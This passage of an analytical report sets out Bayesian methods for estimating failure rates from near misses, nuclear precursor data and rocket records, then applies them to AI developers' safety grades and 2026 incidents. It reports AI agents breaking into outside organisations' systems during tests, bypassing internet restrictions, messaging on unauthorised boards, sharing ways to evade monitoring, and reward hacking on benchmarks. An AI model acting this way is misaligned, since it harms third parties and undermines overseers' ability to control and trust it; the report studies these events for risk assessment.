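Bad management can easily break the first assumption. Suppose half of all organisations have 0.5 near misses a year and a 2 per cent chance that each escalates, while the other half have 1.5 a year and an 8 per cent chance. The averages are still one a year and 5 per cent, but the average rate of serious failures is 0.065 a year, not the 0.050 given by multiplying them. After four harmless near misses in two years, the correct estimate is 0.108. An analyst who assumed independence would get only 0.065, because they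 would overlook that an organisation with so many near misses probably also has poor defences.

### A sign of weakness or of a working defence

People who work on safety disagree about what a harmless near miss shows, because it exposes a weakness but also shows that something prevented an accident. Engineers Ireland, the professional body, describes how the normalisation of deviance seen before *Challenger* also happened with foam strikes during space shuttle launches. After enough safe returns, NASA took the strikes as evidence that a disaster was unlikely, but a foam strike later destroyed *Columbia*.

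In the two-part model, the answer depends on what the analyst was less sure of beforehand. If the near-miss rate has shape *a* and the chance of escalation has a beta (α, β) prior, one more harmless near miss in the same period multiplies the estimate by:

[(a + 1)/a] × [(α + β)/(α + β + 1)]

This is greater than 1 whenever *a* is smaller than α + β. In the example, *a* is 1 and α + β is 20, so the first near miss almost doubles the estimate. If long experience has already shown that the organisation has about one near miss a year, which the analyst represents as gamma (50, 50), four harmless near misses in two years lower the estimate from 0.050 to 0.043. The estimate falls because these near misses barely change the expected rate of near misses but add four cases in which the defences held.

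NASA expected foam strikes, so a safe landing was some evidence that a strike would not destroy the shuttle. The mistake was to give that evidence too much weight. After 50 strikes without a loss, the upper 95 per cent limit on the chance of disaster would still be 6 per cent per strike, assuming all strikes are equally dangerous.

AIHA's *interpreting near misses* describes two versions of the gambler's fallacy. Safety professionals tend to think that a series of near misses makes an accident overdue, while other people conclude that their luck will continue. The estimate in the example rises because the analyst has learned that the near-miss rate is probably higher than expected, not because an accident is overdue. If the analyst already knew both the rate and the chance of escalation exactly, no series of near misses would change the estimate.

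### How the American nuclear regulator scores near misses

If every near miss is given the same chance of escalation, an event stopped by the first of four barriers counts as much as one stopped by the last. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) avoids this by calculating a separate probability for each event. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) reports that the NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor programme began in 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island. The year before, a review committee had recommended that the NRC analyse events that could have been the start of a serious accident. The programme calls these events precursors, and the serious accident it considers is damage to the reactor core.

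The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets out the procedure. Plants must by law report certain events, and Idaho National Laboratory compares each report with a list of criteria. The list includes losses of offsite power, failures of safety systems and anything else that, in the reviewer's experience, could have led to core damage. About 85 per cent of reports meet none of the criteria. An NRC analyst examines the rest. If a simple calculation or argument can't rule an event out, the analyst changes that plant's risk model to match what happened. A second analyst checks the work, and the plant's operator has 30 days to comment on any event the NRC classes as a precursor.

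If something disturbed the plant, such as a loss of power, the model gives the probability of core damage given that disturbance and any equipment that failed. If equipment was out of order but nothing disturbed the plant, the model gives the extra probability of core damage over the time the fault lasted. For example, a broken generator might raise the rate of core damage from 1 to 5 in 100,000 a year. If the generator stays broken for three months, the extra probability is 4 in 100,000 × 0.25, or 1 in 100,000.

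An event generally counts as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million. If the result is at least one in a thousand, the NRC calls the event significant and includes it in reports to Congress. In 1996, a storm cut off offsite power to the Catawba 2 reactor, and for more than two hours an emergency generator could not supply its part of the plant. The result was 2 in 1,000. At Davis-Besse in 2002, the result was 6 in 1,000, based on damage to the lid of the reactor vessel and possible faults in the emergency cooling.

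The threshold is higher for some disturbances. Hunter (2025), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, describes a transformer fire at the Waterford plant with a probability of 6 in a million. The fire did not count as a precursor because the plant's own threshold for such events was 18 in a million, but a faulty valve at South Texas 1, with a preliminary result of 3 in a million, did count. An analyst estimating risk should therefore use the probabilities as well as the number of precursors.

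### What the results have been used for

In 2024, plants submitted 165 reports, and 24 passed the first screening. Nine of these were precursors, and the NRC identified a tenth from an inspection. The NRC sends the finished analyses to plant operators to learn from, and uses the results to correct its risk models and check whether its supervision is working.

Hunter finds no increase in precursors between 2015 and 2024 and concludes that the industry's risk management and the NRC's oversight remain effective. The data provide fairly weak support for that conclusion. Two of the 74 precursors account for about 65 per cent of the total risk, so one more bad event could have changed the result. Failed emergency generators also caused 16 precursors in the last three years, equalling the highest three-year total in the programme's history.

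The programme has also produced failure rates for the industry. Sattison reports that the 169 precursors from 1969 to 1979 implied 2.3 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years, while the 58 from 1980 and 1981 implied only 0.16. He attributes the lower risk to more reliable systems, extra protection and failures that were less likely to occur together. However, he warns against reading trends from the programme's reports because the NRC changed its selection rules and models so often. The reports list 63 precursors for 1987 and 32 for 1988, but almost all of that drop came from a new threshold. The 1988 count left out events with less than a one-in-a-million chance of leading to core damage, and only 33 of the 1987 events would have qualified under that rule.

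The accuracy of the probabilities also depends on the risk models. Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, argue that these models systematically underestimate failure because they usually include only known causes. In a new system, those can be a small fraction of the total. Near misses can help identify the missing causes. Maggio, Groen and colleagues, in *Development of NASA's Accident Precursor Analysis Process*, use anomalies on the space shuttle to learn which failure mechanisms are at work, since general failure statistics may not show them.

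Few other industries could copy the programme easily. Sattison considers compliance with the reporting rules virtually absolute, because the NRC has inspectors stationed at every plant and can impose severe penalties. Elsewhere, differences between workplaces bias how often people report near misses, as Shinohara, Kotani and Tsukada found for near-incidents involving human error. In the earlier example, an organisation that had four near misses but reported only one would get an estimate of 0.032 instead of 0.069. Where there are no inspectors, an assessor should count only near misses that are difficult to hide, or leave all near misses out of comparisons between organisations.

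### Counting one event twice

Eight of the ten precursors in 2024 came from inspection findings about how the plants were run. If an assessor raises a plant's multiplier because of such a finding and then updates the estimate on the precursor, the same problem, such as a broken generator, raises the estimate twice.

In the opening example, the organisation had a multiplier of 1.5, and one failure in three years raised its estimate to 0.089. Suppose its audit score was poor only because the auditors had marked it down for that failure. The correct multiplier is then 1, which gives a gamma (1.5, 37.5) prior with a mean of 0.04, and the estimate after the failure is 2.5/40.5 = 0.062. Counting the failure twice makes the estimate 44 per cent too high.

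As with safety-climate surveys, the simplest way to avoid counting an event twice is to update only on events after the date of the scores. If the scores must be recent, the assessor can list every event that influenced them and remove those events from the record. When a near miss escalates, the two-part model already includes the serious failure, so using that failure again to update the total rate would also count it twice.

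The NRC has to prevent a similar error in its own models. The models already include a general probability that a component is out of service for maintenance, so an analyst who adds a particular maintenance job must remove that probability.

### Giving old data less weight

All these updates assume that the failure rate stays constant. If an organisation has replaced its managers or its main product, its old record may be a poor guide to its current failure rate. One remedy is to multiply the old failures and exposure by a weight below 1, as with the loosely similar rocket flights.

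Suppose the prior is gamma(1.5, 25) and the organisation had two failures in four years before a reorganisation and none in the year since. The table shows the estimate for different weights.

| Weight of the old years | Shape, exposure | Mean rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5, 30 | 0.117 |
| 0.5 | 2.5, 28 | 0.089 |
| 0.25 | 2, 27 | 0.074 |
| 0 | 1.5, 26 | 0.058 |

The weight given to older years can by itself halve the estimate, so the assessor should fix both the weight and the period of the record in advance. The assessor should apply the same weight to failures and exposure, because discounting only the failures would make the older years look safer than they were.

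Without a clear date of change, the analyst can reduce the weight of older data gradually, for example by 20 per cent for each year of age. The total weight of the record can then never exceed 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 5 years. With a prior strength of 25 years, the estimate could not fall below 1.5/30 = 0.05, even if the organisation never failed again. Heavy discounting therefore means that the prior always has a strong influence on the estimate. Alternatively, the analyst can let the failure rate drift from year to year, as in the dynamic Poisson-gamma models of Flores and colleagues.

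### Growing reliability and the Falcon 9

Discounting allows for change but doesn't predict its direction. Engineers who expect a product to improve as they find and correct its faults use reliability-growth models instead. Everett and Dezfuli (2016), in *A Bayesian Approach to Reliability Growth Modeling Using the SpaceX Falcon 9*, applied one to a rocket that had flown 19 times. The first 18 flights succeeded and the last failed. For a rocket that is improving, their model is:

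failure probability on flight T = α × T^(−β)

Here α is the failure probability on the first flight and β is the speed of improvement. If β is 0.45, each doubling of the number of flights cuts the failure probability by 27 per cent. If β is 0, the failure probability stays the same. The researchers also allowed negative values, for a rocket that is getting worse.

The researchers used a uniform prior from 0 to 1 for α and a triangular prior from −0.5 to 1, peaking at 0.45, for β. They based the prior for β on an engineering handbook, in which almost all improvement programmes fall between 0.3 and 0.6, and on values of 0.41 to 0.50 for the space shuttle and two other rockets. Those three values are the peaks of posterior distributions. If the researchers calculated them with the same prior, the values support it less than they appear to.

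The likelihood is the product of the 18 success probabilities and the final failure probability, so the order of the flights matters. The record alone fits a slightly negative β best, which would mean the rocket is getting worse. With the prior included, the model still shows improvement, and the average failure probability for the twentieth flight is 6.2 per cent.

This is reasonable because one late failure is weak evidence of decline. If a rocket with a constant failure probability fails once in 19 flights, the chance that the failure happens on the last flight is 5.3 per cent. With a β of 0.45 and a low failure probability, the chance is about 3.3 per cent. A failure on the last flight is therefore only 1.6 times as likely without improvement as with it, which is too small a difference to overturn what engineers know from other rockets.

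The choice of method matters more than the timing. In the second row below, each flight has 10 per cent less weight than the one after it.

| Method | Failure probability on flight 20 |
|---|---|
| Constant probability, uniform prior | 9.5% |
| Discounted record, uniform prior | 19% |
| Everett and Dezfuli's growth model | 6.2% |

Discounting gives an estimate three times the growth model's because the only failure was the most recent flight. The 19 flights don't show which method's assumption is correct. A growth model makes sense for a product that engineers keep testing and correcting, while discounting is better when the analyst knows only that something has changed.

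Everett and Dezfuli wanted to know whether the rocket would become safe enough for astronauts. NASA's limit was a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing the crew during ascent. If the escape system worked 85 per cent of the time, the rocket needed to be 99.3 per cent reliable. The model gave a 3 per cent chance that it would be that reliable on the next flight and a 6 per cent chance by the fortieth. Even without another failure, the average reliability estimate would not reach 99.3 per cent until flight 129.

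The researchers also calculated what the model would have predicted before each flight. After a run of successes, its estimate of the rocket's reliability at the eighth flight would have been higher than the one it gave for that flight once the failure was known.

### Learning and new hazards

An organisation may lower its failure rate by correcting the cause of a serious failure, or raise it by starting a more dangerous activity. In the reorganisation example, the estimate at the end of the four years before the reorganisation was 3.5/29 = 0.121. The next table shows how different assumptions about the change affect the estimate after the year without a failure.

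| Assumption | Mean rate per year |
|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 0.117 |
| Learning halved the rate | 0.059 |
| A new hazard doubled the rate | 0.226 |
| Halving and doubling equally likely | 0.135 |
| Old record discounted to a quarter | 0.074 |

An analyst who has no idea whether the rate halved or doubled should raise the estimate slightly, to 0.135. Discounting instead lowers it to 0.074, because it moves the estimate back towards the prior, which in this case is more favourable than the organisation's record. That is justified if the reorganisation has made the company more like a typical one, but not if the analyst is only unsure which way the rate changed.

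An organisation also has to learn a lot from a failure to offset the increase in its estimated probability of another. In the opening example, the repair would have to prevent a third of all the organisation's serious failures, not just repeats of the last one, to bring the estimate back from 0.089 to 0.060. After the Falcon 9 failure, which investigators traced to a defective strut, SpaceX stopped using that type of strut, planned to test each replacement and added quality audits throughout the rocket. Of these changes, only the audits could prevent failures that weren't caused by struts.

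New hazards can undo such progress. *Knowledge Management in High-Hazard Industries* (2004) observes that whenever the nuclear industry thought it could anticipate its problems, unexpected ones appeared, such as stress corrosion cracking. A growth model fitted to the earlier years would have predicted further improvement.

Near misses can reveal a rise in hazard sooner than serious failures do. Suppose an organisation averages one near miss a year, 5 per cent of near misses escalate into serious failures, and a new activity doubles the near-miss rate. An alarm set to go off at the sixth near miss within three years would detect the change 55 per cent of the time, and would go off 8 per cent of the time if nothing had changed. An alarm set to go off at the first serious failure in the same period would detect the change only 26 per cent of the time, and give a false alarm 14 per cent of the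 time.

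## What is known about individual AI developers

An analyst needs organisational indicators and a record of failures and near misses to estimate how often an AI developer will have a serious failure. Outside organisations have graded the safety practices of the largest developers, and in 2026 several of those developers disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers. However, the grades depend heavily on what each company chooses to publish, and the record contains only incidents that somebody noticed and reported.

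### Grades for nine companies

The nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026, mostly from company documents, news reports and benchmark results, and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside reviewers then graded the companies in the domains they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain grades.

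| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
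| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The scores are more useful than the letter grades. A C+ is worth 2.3 points and a B- is worth 2.7, so the institute seems to round scores down to the nearest letter grade. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points, but the institute gives it a C+ in one passage of its report.

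The index covers much more than the risk of a serious failure. Its current harms domain includes watermarking, user privacy and military contracts, and its information-sharing domain includes whether a company publishes the standing instructions it gives its models. An analyst estimating how often a company's agents will act without authorisation would care more about the indicator for internal monitoring and control, one of four in the existential safety domain. The institute publishes grades only for whole domains, so the analyst can't separate that indicator from the company's research output and its support for outside researchers.

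Anthropic's lead over OpenAI depends on which domains' letter grades the analyst averages. The lead is 0.45 points across all six domains, but only 0.13 across the three that seem closest to the problem of unauthorised actions (risk assessment, safety frameworks and existential safety).

SaferAI, the organisation behind the cyberattack elicitation described earlier, rates only the safety frameworks in which developers set out how they will manage severe risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) applied 65 weighted criteria to the frameworks of 12 companies, covering how each company commits to identifying, analysing, treating and governing risk. In SaferAI's 2025 ratings, Anthropic scored 35 per cent, OpenAI 33, Meta 22, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 18, and no company was rated above "weak". SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026.

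Anthropic and OpenAI rank highest in both the SaferAI and Future of Life Institute ratings, but the ratings are correlated, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The Institute used SaferAI's indicators for its safety frameworks domain and drew on SaferAI's evidence, although its own reviewers did the scoring. An analyst should therefore choose one rating or average the two before deriving a multiplier.

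### Why a grade is not a probability

Anthropic's score of 2.66 and Mistral's 0.33 are points converted from letter grades that reviewers assigned by judgement, so the eightfold ratio between them does not measure how much safer Anthropic is. To compare the two developers' failure rates, an analyst would need to know how much the rate falls with each extra point. Mistral's rate would be five times Anthropic's if each point halved the rate, but only 1.3 times as high if each point cut it by a tenth. Only records of actual failures could show which assumption is closer to the truth, and evidence from other industries suggests that dozens of failures would be needed.

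eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* makes a similar point for business customers. The scores do not certify how safely a particular model performs in use, so eWeek considers the index more useful for judging how a supplier is governed than for ranking products.

Another difficulty is that the reviewers graded against absolute standards, while a multiplier compares a company with a typical one. For example, every company scored D+ or lower for existential safety, and a weakness they all share belongs in the generic rate.

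According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if their systems came close to certain danger limits, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. This resembles the drift that Barkett and colleagues describe. Because all four companies show it, it hardly helps to tell them apart.

### What silence does to a score

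The institute relies mainly on public information and acknowledges that it often can't tell a company with poor practices from one that discloses little about its practices. It also has to assume that companies' official reports are true.

Five of the nine companies completed the survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) lists the other four as Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Every company that completed the survey scored higher than every company that did not, although Z.ai scored only 0.01 higher than Alibaba. Those that completed it averaged 1.83, and the others averaged 0.58.

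Not answering the survey lowers a company's score directly, because answering is one of the 37 indicators. It can also lower the score indirectly, by leaving reviewers without evidence on other indicators. But companies with little to report may be less willing to answer, so non-response may not explain the whole gap. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh when it did not submit answers for the first time since the original edition, and outsiders can't tell how much of the fall reflects a real decline.

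When a company publishes nothing about its internal monitoring, how much an analyst should infer depends on how often companies with good monitoring also publish nothing. Suppose half of all companies have good monitoring, and 70 per cent of those with bad monitoring publish nothing about it. If 20 per cent of those with good monitoring also publish nothing, a silent company has a 78 per cent chance of having bad monitoring. If that 20 per cent is instead 60 per cent, the chance is 54 per cent, barely above the 50 per cent the analyst started with.

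The second assumption may be closer to the truth for Chinese companies. The institute points out that they face binding rules and government standards where American companies make voluntary commitments, so they may have less reason to publish their own safety policies. It therefore gave reviewers a summary of the Chinese rules, but left them to decide how to allow for the difference.

Leaving out the information-sharing domain does not change the order of the top four companies or of the bottom three, so that domain alone does not determine the ranking. But the other domains also depend on disclosure, so no recalculation can entirely remove the influence of disclosure.

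Disclosure also changes over time. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures how much companies reveal about their main models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). The researchers had added indicators and companies, which may explain part of the fall. IBM scored highest, with 95 points, but the score measures openness, not model quality.

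### Incidents disclosed in 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* explains that the agents attacked Hugging Face and one other outside service while trying to solve evaluation tasks. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, linked it to the break-in the next day and made its role public on 21 July.

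Hugging Face had already announced on 16 July that autonomous AI agents had attacked it. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, by the software developer Willison, OpenAI connected that attack to its own internal investigation when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials found in the investigation and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta followed within weeks, both announcing that their models had hacked real systems during testing before release. Anthropic said its breaches happened during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Reuters reported a fourth Anthropic incident in September. Google also disclosed a case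 in 2026, involving the same outside testing partner as Meta's.

OpenAI had further incidents. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (Associated Press, 2026) describes agents that probed American government websites over the summer. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) describes an agent that got round internet restrictions during a training run on 20 September.

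The table lists the cases that can be dated at least roughly. "By" marks the latest possible date.

| Developer | Incident | Happened | Discovered | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Break-in at Hugging Face and another service | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 21 July |
| OpenAI | Agents probed government websites | Summer | By 25 September | By 25 September |
| OpenAI | Agent got round internet restrictions in training | 20 September | By 25 September | By 25 September |
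| Anthropic | Breaches of three organisations in tests | From April | By 30 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic | Fourth hacking incident | By September | By September | September |
| Meta | Real systems hacked in tests | By August | By August | July or August |

The Insider's *Исследователи нашли в системе мониторинга OpenAI уязвимость*, a Russian-language article from October, cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had used a German-language wiki to share ways to get round restrictions and hide what they did. This may be a separate incident or part of one already in the table.

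An analyst who counted public incidents at the end of June would have recorded none of Anthropic's, although at least one had probably happened two months earlier. Because of such delays, the most recent months of the record are always likely to be incomplete. The analyst should either end the count a few months before the present or allow for incidents that have not yet become public.

The record also contains near misses. OpenAI traces the July attack to training runs that began in May and June. In those runs, agents found ways to communicate with one another and reach the internet even where OpenAI had enabled neither. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published an outside investigation in August. But OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report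 on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Outsiders therefore depend mostly on OpenAI's own account of what happened in May and June.

### One event or three

The number of events depends on what the analyst treats as one event. If each series of tests is one event, OpenAI's July attack and Anthropic's breaches in misconfigured evaluations count as one each. If each outside organisation is one event, OpenAI has two and Anthropic has three. Counting agents would put OpenAI ahead. *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports METR's finding that about 700 agents took part in the attack and about 1,200 exchanged messages on an unauthorised board.

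With the prior from the opening example, counting three failures in three years instead of one would raise the estimate from 0.089 to 0.161 a year.

To decide how many failures to count, the analyst can ask whether correcting the first problem would have prevented the others. If the same faulty set-up let Anthropic's models reach all three organisations, the analyst should count one failure and treat the number of victims as a measure of its severity. If staff made a separate mistake each time, the analyst should count three. Three different models were involved, which is a reason to look for separate mistakes, but one faulty set-up can affect several models.

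Which incidents count also depends on how the analyst defines a serious failure. If it means an agent gaining unauthorised access to another organisation's systems, the attack on Hugging Face and the breaches at Anthropic and Meta qualify. The training run of 20 September would be a near miss, because the agent escaped its restrictions but only put questions to an outside chatbot. The probing of government websites would qualify only if an agent got in.

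An analyst who has to choose this definition after the events should publish the counts under two or three reasonable versions of it.

### Shared causes

The Meta and Google cases are not independent, because they share a testing partner. Suppose a contractor has a 10 per cent chance each year of making a mistake that affects both of its clients. Both clients would then have an incident in 10 per cent of years. If each client had its own contractor with the same chance of a mistake, both would have an incident in only 1 per cent of years.

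Counting both incidents makes the analyst too confident, because two incidents with one cause carry about as much information as one. It does not make the average rate too high, because the expected number of incidents for the two clients together is 0.2 a year whether or not the incidents share a cause. When estimating the generic rate, the analyst can correct for the overconfidence by halving both the failures and the exposure of the two companies, which leaves their observed rate unchanged but gives it half the weight.

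Developers can share causes of failure even if they don't share a contractor. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get past a hacking evaluation that the Washington Examiner describes as common. If several companies test their models on the same tasks in similar software, a weakness in the test may lead all their agents to the same behaviour. In a hierarchical model that treated each company's failures as independent, the resulting similarity would count as evidence that the companies manage risk equally well.

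When a contractor used by two developers causes an incident, it still counts in each developer's record, because each chose the contractor and could have checked its work. But if both developers then hire a better contractor, both failure rates fall, and the analyst should reduce both estimates together.

### Why the public record misleads

The number of incidents that a developer makes public depends on four things:

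disclosed incidents = failure rate × exposure × chance of detection × chance of disclosure

An analyst wants to know a developer's failure rate but sees only the apparent number of incidents. In the invented example below, developer B's agents cause twice as many incidents as developer A's, but A appears to have three times as many as B.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions | 10 | 20 |
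| Share detected | 80% | 40% |
| Share of those disclosed | 75% | 25% |
| Public incidents | 6 | 2 |

The difference could be even larger after accounting for how many agents each ran. If A ran ten times as many as B, its true rate per run would be only a twentieth of B's.

Detection is incomplete even at a company that has invested in it. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reports that researchers estimated only about 75 to 94 per cent of internal traffic from OpenAI's more powerful agents was eligible for monitoring. An agent that can choose where to act may also misbehave more often where it is not monitored, and the share of incidents missed would then be higher than the share of traffic left unmonitored.

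Whether an incident is discovered also depends partly on luck. Hugging Face noticed the July attack itself, but a small firm with no security staff might never have done so. In an earlier case at Alibaba, listed in the Future of Life Institute's record of incidents, an agent in training diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. The company's firewall triggered an alert about the activity, which the research team had not noticed.

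Candour is harder to measure because companies that find problems may keep quiet about them. Alibaba's researchers described their incident in a paper about the system, and the index's reviewers credited the company with handling it properly, but other companies may have found similar behaviour and not disclosed it. The burst of disclosures after July 2026 may also partly reflect more searching, since the news about OpenAI gave every developer a reason to check its old test logs. In that case, an analyst who fitted a trend to the disclosure dates would find a sudden rise in incidents that had actually built up over several months.

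### Comparing the grades with the incidents

The Future of Life Institute's index covers evidence only up to 3 June. Incidents disclosed in July and afterwards look like a natural test of its grades, because the reviewers could not have known about them, even though some had already happened.

At face value, companies with better grades have more incidents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta are all in the index's top four. If three of the nine companies were picked at random, all three would be in the top four less than 5 per cent of the time.

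Developers with more capable models are likely to run more agents and more hacking tests, so they have more exposure to this kind of failure. They may also monitor their agents more closely, and all three answered the institute's survey, which suggests that they are more willing to disclose failures. These differences could produce the same pattern whether the true failure rate rose with the grade, fell with it or was unrelated to it, so the pattern does not show that good safety practices cause break-ins.

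The incidents may plausibly reflect openness, but supporters of the index can't dismiss them on that basis, because the same explanation would fit any number of incidents at a highly graded company. The incidents therefore can't support the grades either. A fair test would need many more failures, the number of agent runs at each company, and similar standards of monitoring and reporting.

The reviewers' comments gave better warning of the risks of internal use than their grades did. They criticised OpenAI for completing outside testing of its models only after a period of broad internal use, and recommended that it assess the risks of such use beforehand. Five weeks after the reviewers stopped collecting evidence, an internal research model that OpenAI had never intended to release drove the attack on Hugging Face. But the reviewers found that companies across the industry had neglected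 these risks, so their warning did not identify OpenAI as more likely to fail than the others.

On 26 June, METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and reported a higher rate of detected cheating than for any public model it had tested in the same set-up. Cheating here means exploiting faults in the test or using forbidden methods instead of solving the task. The agents that attacked Hugging Face two weeks later were also looking for a way round a test. This is one suggestive case, because those agents ran on a different model and METR notes that the wording of its prompts can affect how often models cheat. Still, it supports choosing indicators that measure the relevant behaviour over broad grades for governance.

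### New sources of evidence

Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access to its internal systems, can examine things that no public document reveals. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026. The researchers found several ways agents could have escaped monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed the faults affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the repairs. OpenAI received the full findings and could remove sensitive details from the summary released to the public in October.

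OpenAI has since extended the arrangement. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors of its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The terms cover conflicts of interest, conversations with employees and the publication of results. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the scheme falls short of a September pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to match Anthropic's plan to give evaluators the same access as employees.

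Such reports will eventually make it easier to compare companies, but at first they will make it harder. A company that lets evaluators in will have more known faults than one that does not, and an analyst who raised its multiplier for each fault would penalise it for being inspected. The analyst can instead use the findings to estimate how much of the company's activity goes unmonitored, and so how many incidents may be missing from its record. Comparing the faults themselves makes sense only between companies that have had similar inspections.

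METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers several developers, each of which provided its most capable internal model and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR assessed companies instead of single models and designed the exercise to be repeated, both of which an analyst needs to follow a company's risk over time. The participants approved which non-public information could appear, so the public version may leave out the least flattering facts.

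The White House accord of 29 September 2026 could widen access to evidence of this kind. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Such evidence would be particularly informative for xAI, which did not answer the index's survey. But the accord is voluntary, and it does not cover Mistral or the three Chinese companies in the index.

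With legal duties, less would depend on each company's goodwill. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 will require independent audits from 2028. The index's reviewers think such laws can hold companies to account, provided that governments enforce them and companies do not treat them as box-ticking. An audit that only checked whether a company followed its own safety framework would favour companies with undemanding frameworks, so the analyst would need to read the framework as well as the audit result.

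Measured rates of bad behaviour are available for many models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker covering 17 benchmarks, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8 per cent of the time, two Anthropic models 4.1 per cent, xAI's Grok 4.7 50.9 per cent and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8 per cent. However, two other Google models came first on resistance to hidden malicious instructions.

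These figures are frequencies, unlike grades, and come from a known number of trials with the same test for every model. However, they measure how models behave in artificial scenarios, and a company can run a badly behaved model safely if it controls what the model can access. OpenAI's low rate in December is also weak evidence about its agents in July, because the model was different and the company had had five months to learn from the attack.

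A reliable measure of exposure would be the most valuable addition for estimating a failure rate. Auditors or embedded evaluators could record how many times each developer runs agents in a quarter, what share of those runs it monitors, and how many unauthorised actions it finds, using a common definition. A developer could publish these three numbers without revealing how its models work.

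## A worked estimate for two AI developers and the decisions it can support

Without such figures for real companies, an example of the whole calculation has to use invented inputs for developers A and B, so the results do not apply to any actual company. The example shows how much the estimate depends on choices that an analyst of a real developer would also have to make, and which decisions the estimate could support despite that dependence.

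### Two developers, step by step

The analyst defines a serious failure as an incident in which a developer's AI agents enter another organisation's systems without permission and cause losses of at least $50 million. An expert panel expects 100 typical developers to have a total of 100 such failures over ten years, so the generic rate is 0.10 per developer per year.

An assessor then scores each developer from 0 to 1 on four equally weighted indicators. B has published nothing about two of the indicators, so it gets zero for both.

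| Indicator | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of agents | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Control of agents' network access | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Independence of safety staff | 0.7 | 0 (not disclosed) |
| Speed of correcting audit findings | 0.6 | 0 (not disclosed) |
| Average score, s | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The analyst converts the score into a multiplier:

multiplier = 3^(1 − 2s)

A score of 0.5 gives a multiplier of 1. The multiplier can range from 1/3 to 3, as suggested earlier for an analyst with no failure data to justify a wider range. A's multiplier is 0.58 and B's is 1.73, so their starting rates are 0.058 and 0.173 failures a year.

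Over the next two years, A has one serious failure and B has none. Before updating, the analyst must choose the shape of the prior. A shape of 0.5 implies that the true failure rates of developers with the same score have a standard deviation of 141 per cent of their mean, and a shape of 2 implies 71 per cent. Nobody has measured this spread for AI developers, so either shape is defensible.

| | A, shape 0.5 | B, shape 0.5 | A, shape 2 | B, shape 2 |
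|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting rate per year | 0.058 | 0.173 | 0.058 | 0.173 |
| Prior strength (years) | 8.7 | 2.9 | 34.6 | 11.5 |
| Failures in 2 years | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Posterior mean per year | 0.141 | 0.102 | 0.082 | 0.148 |
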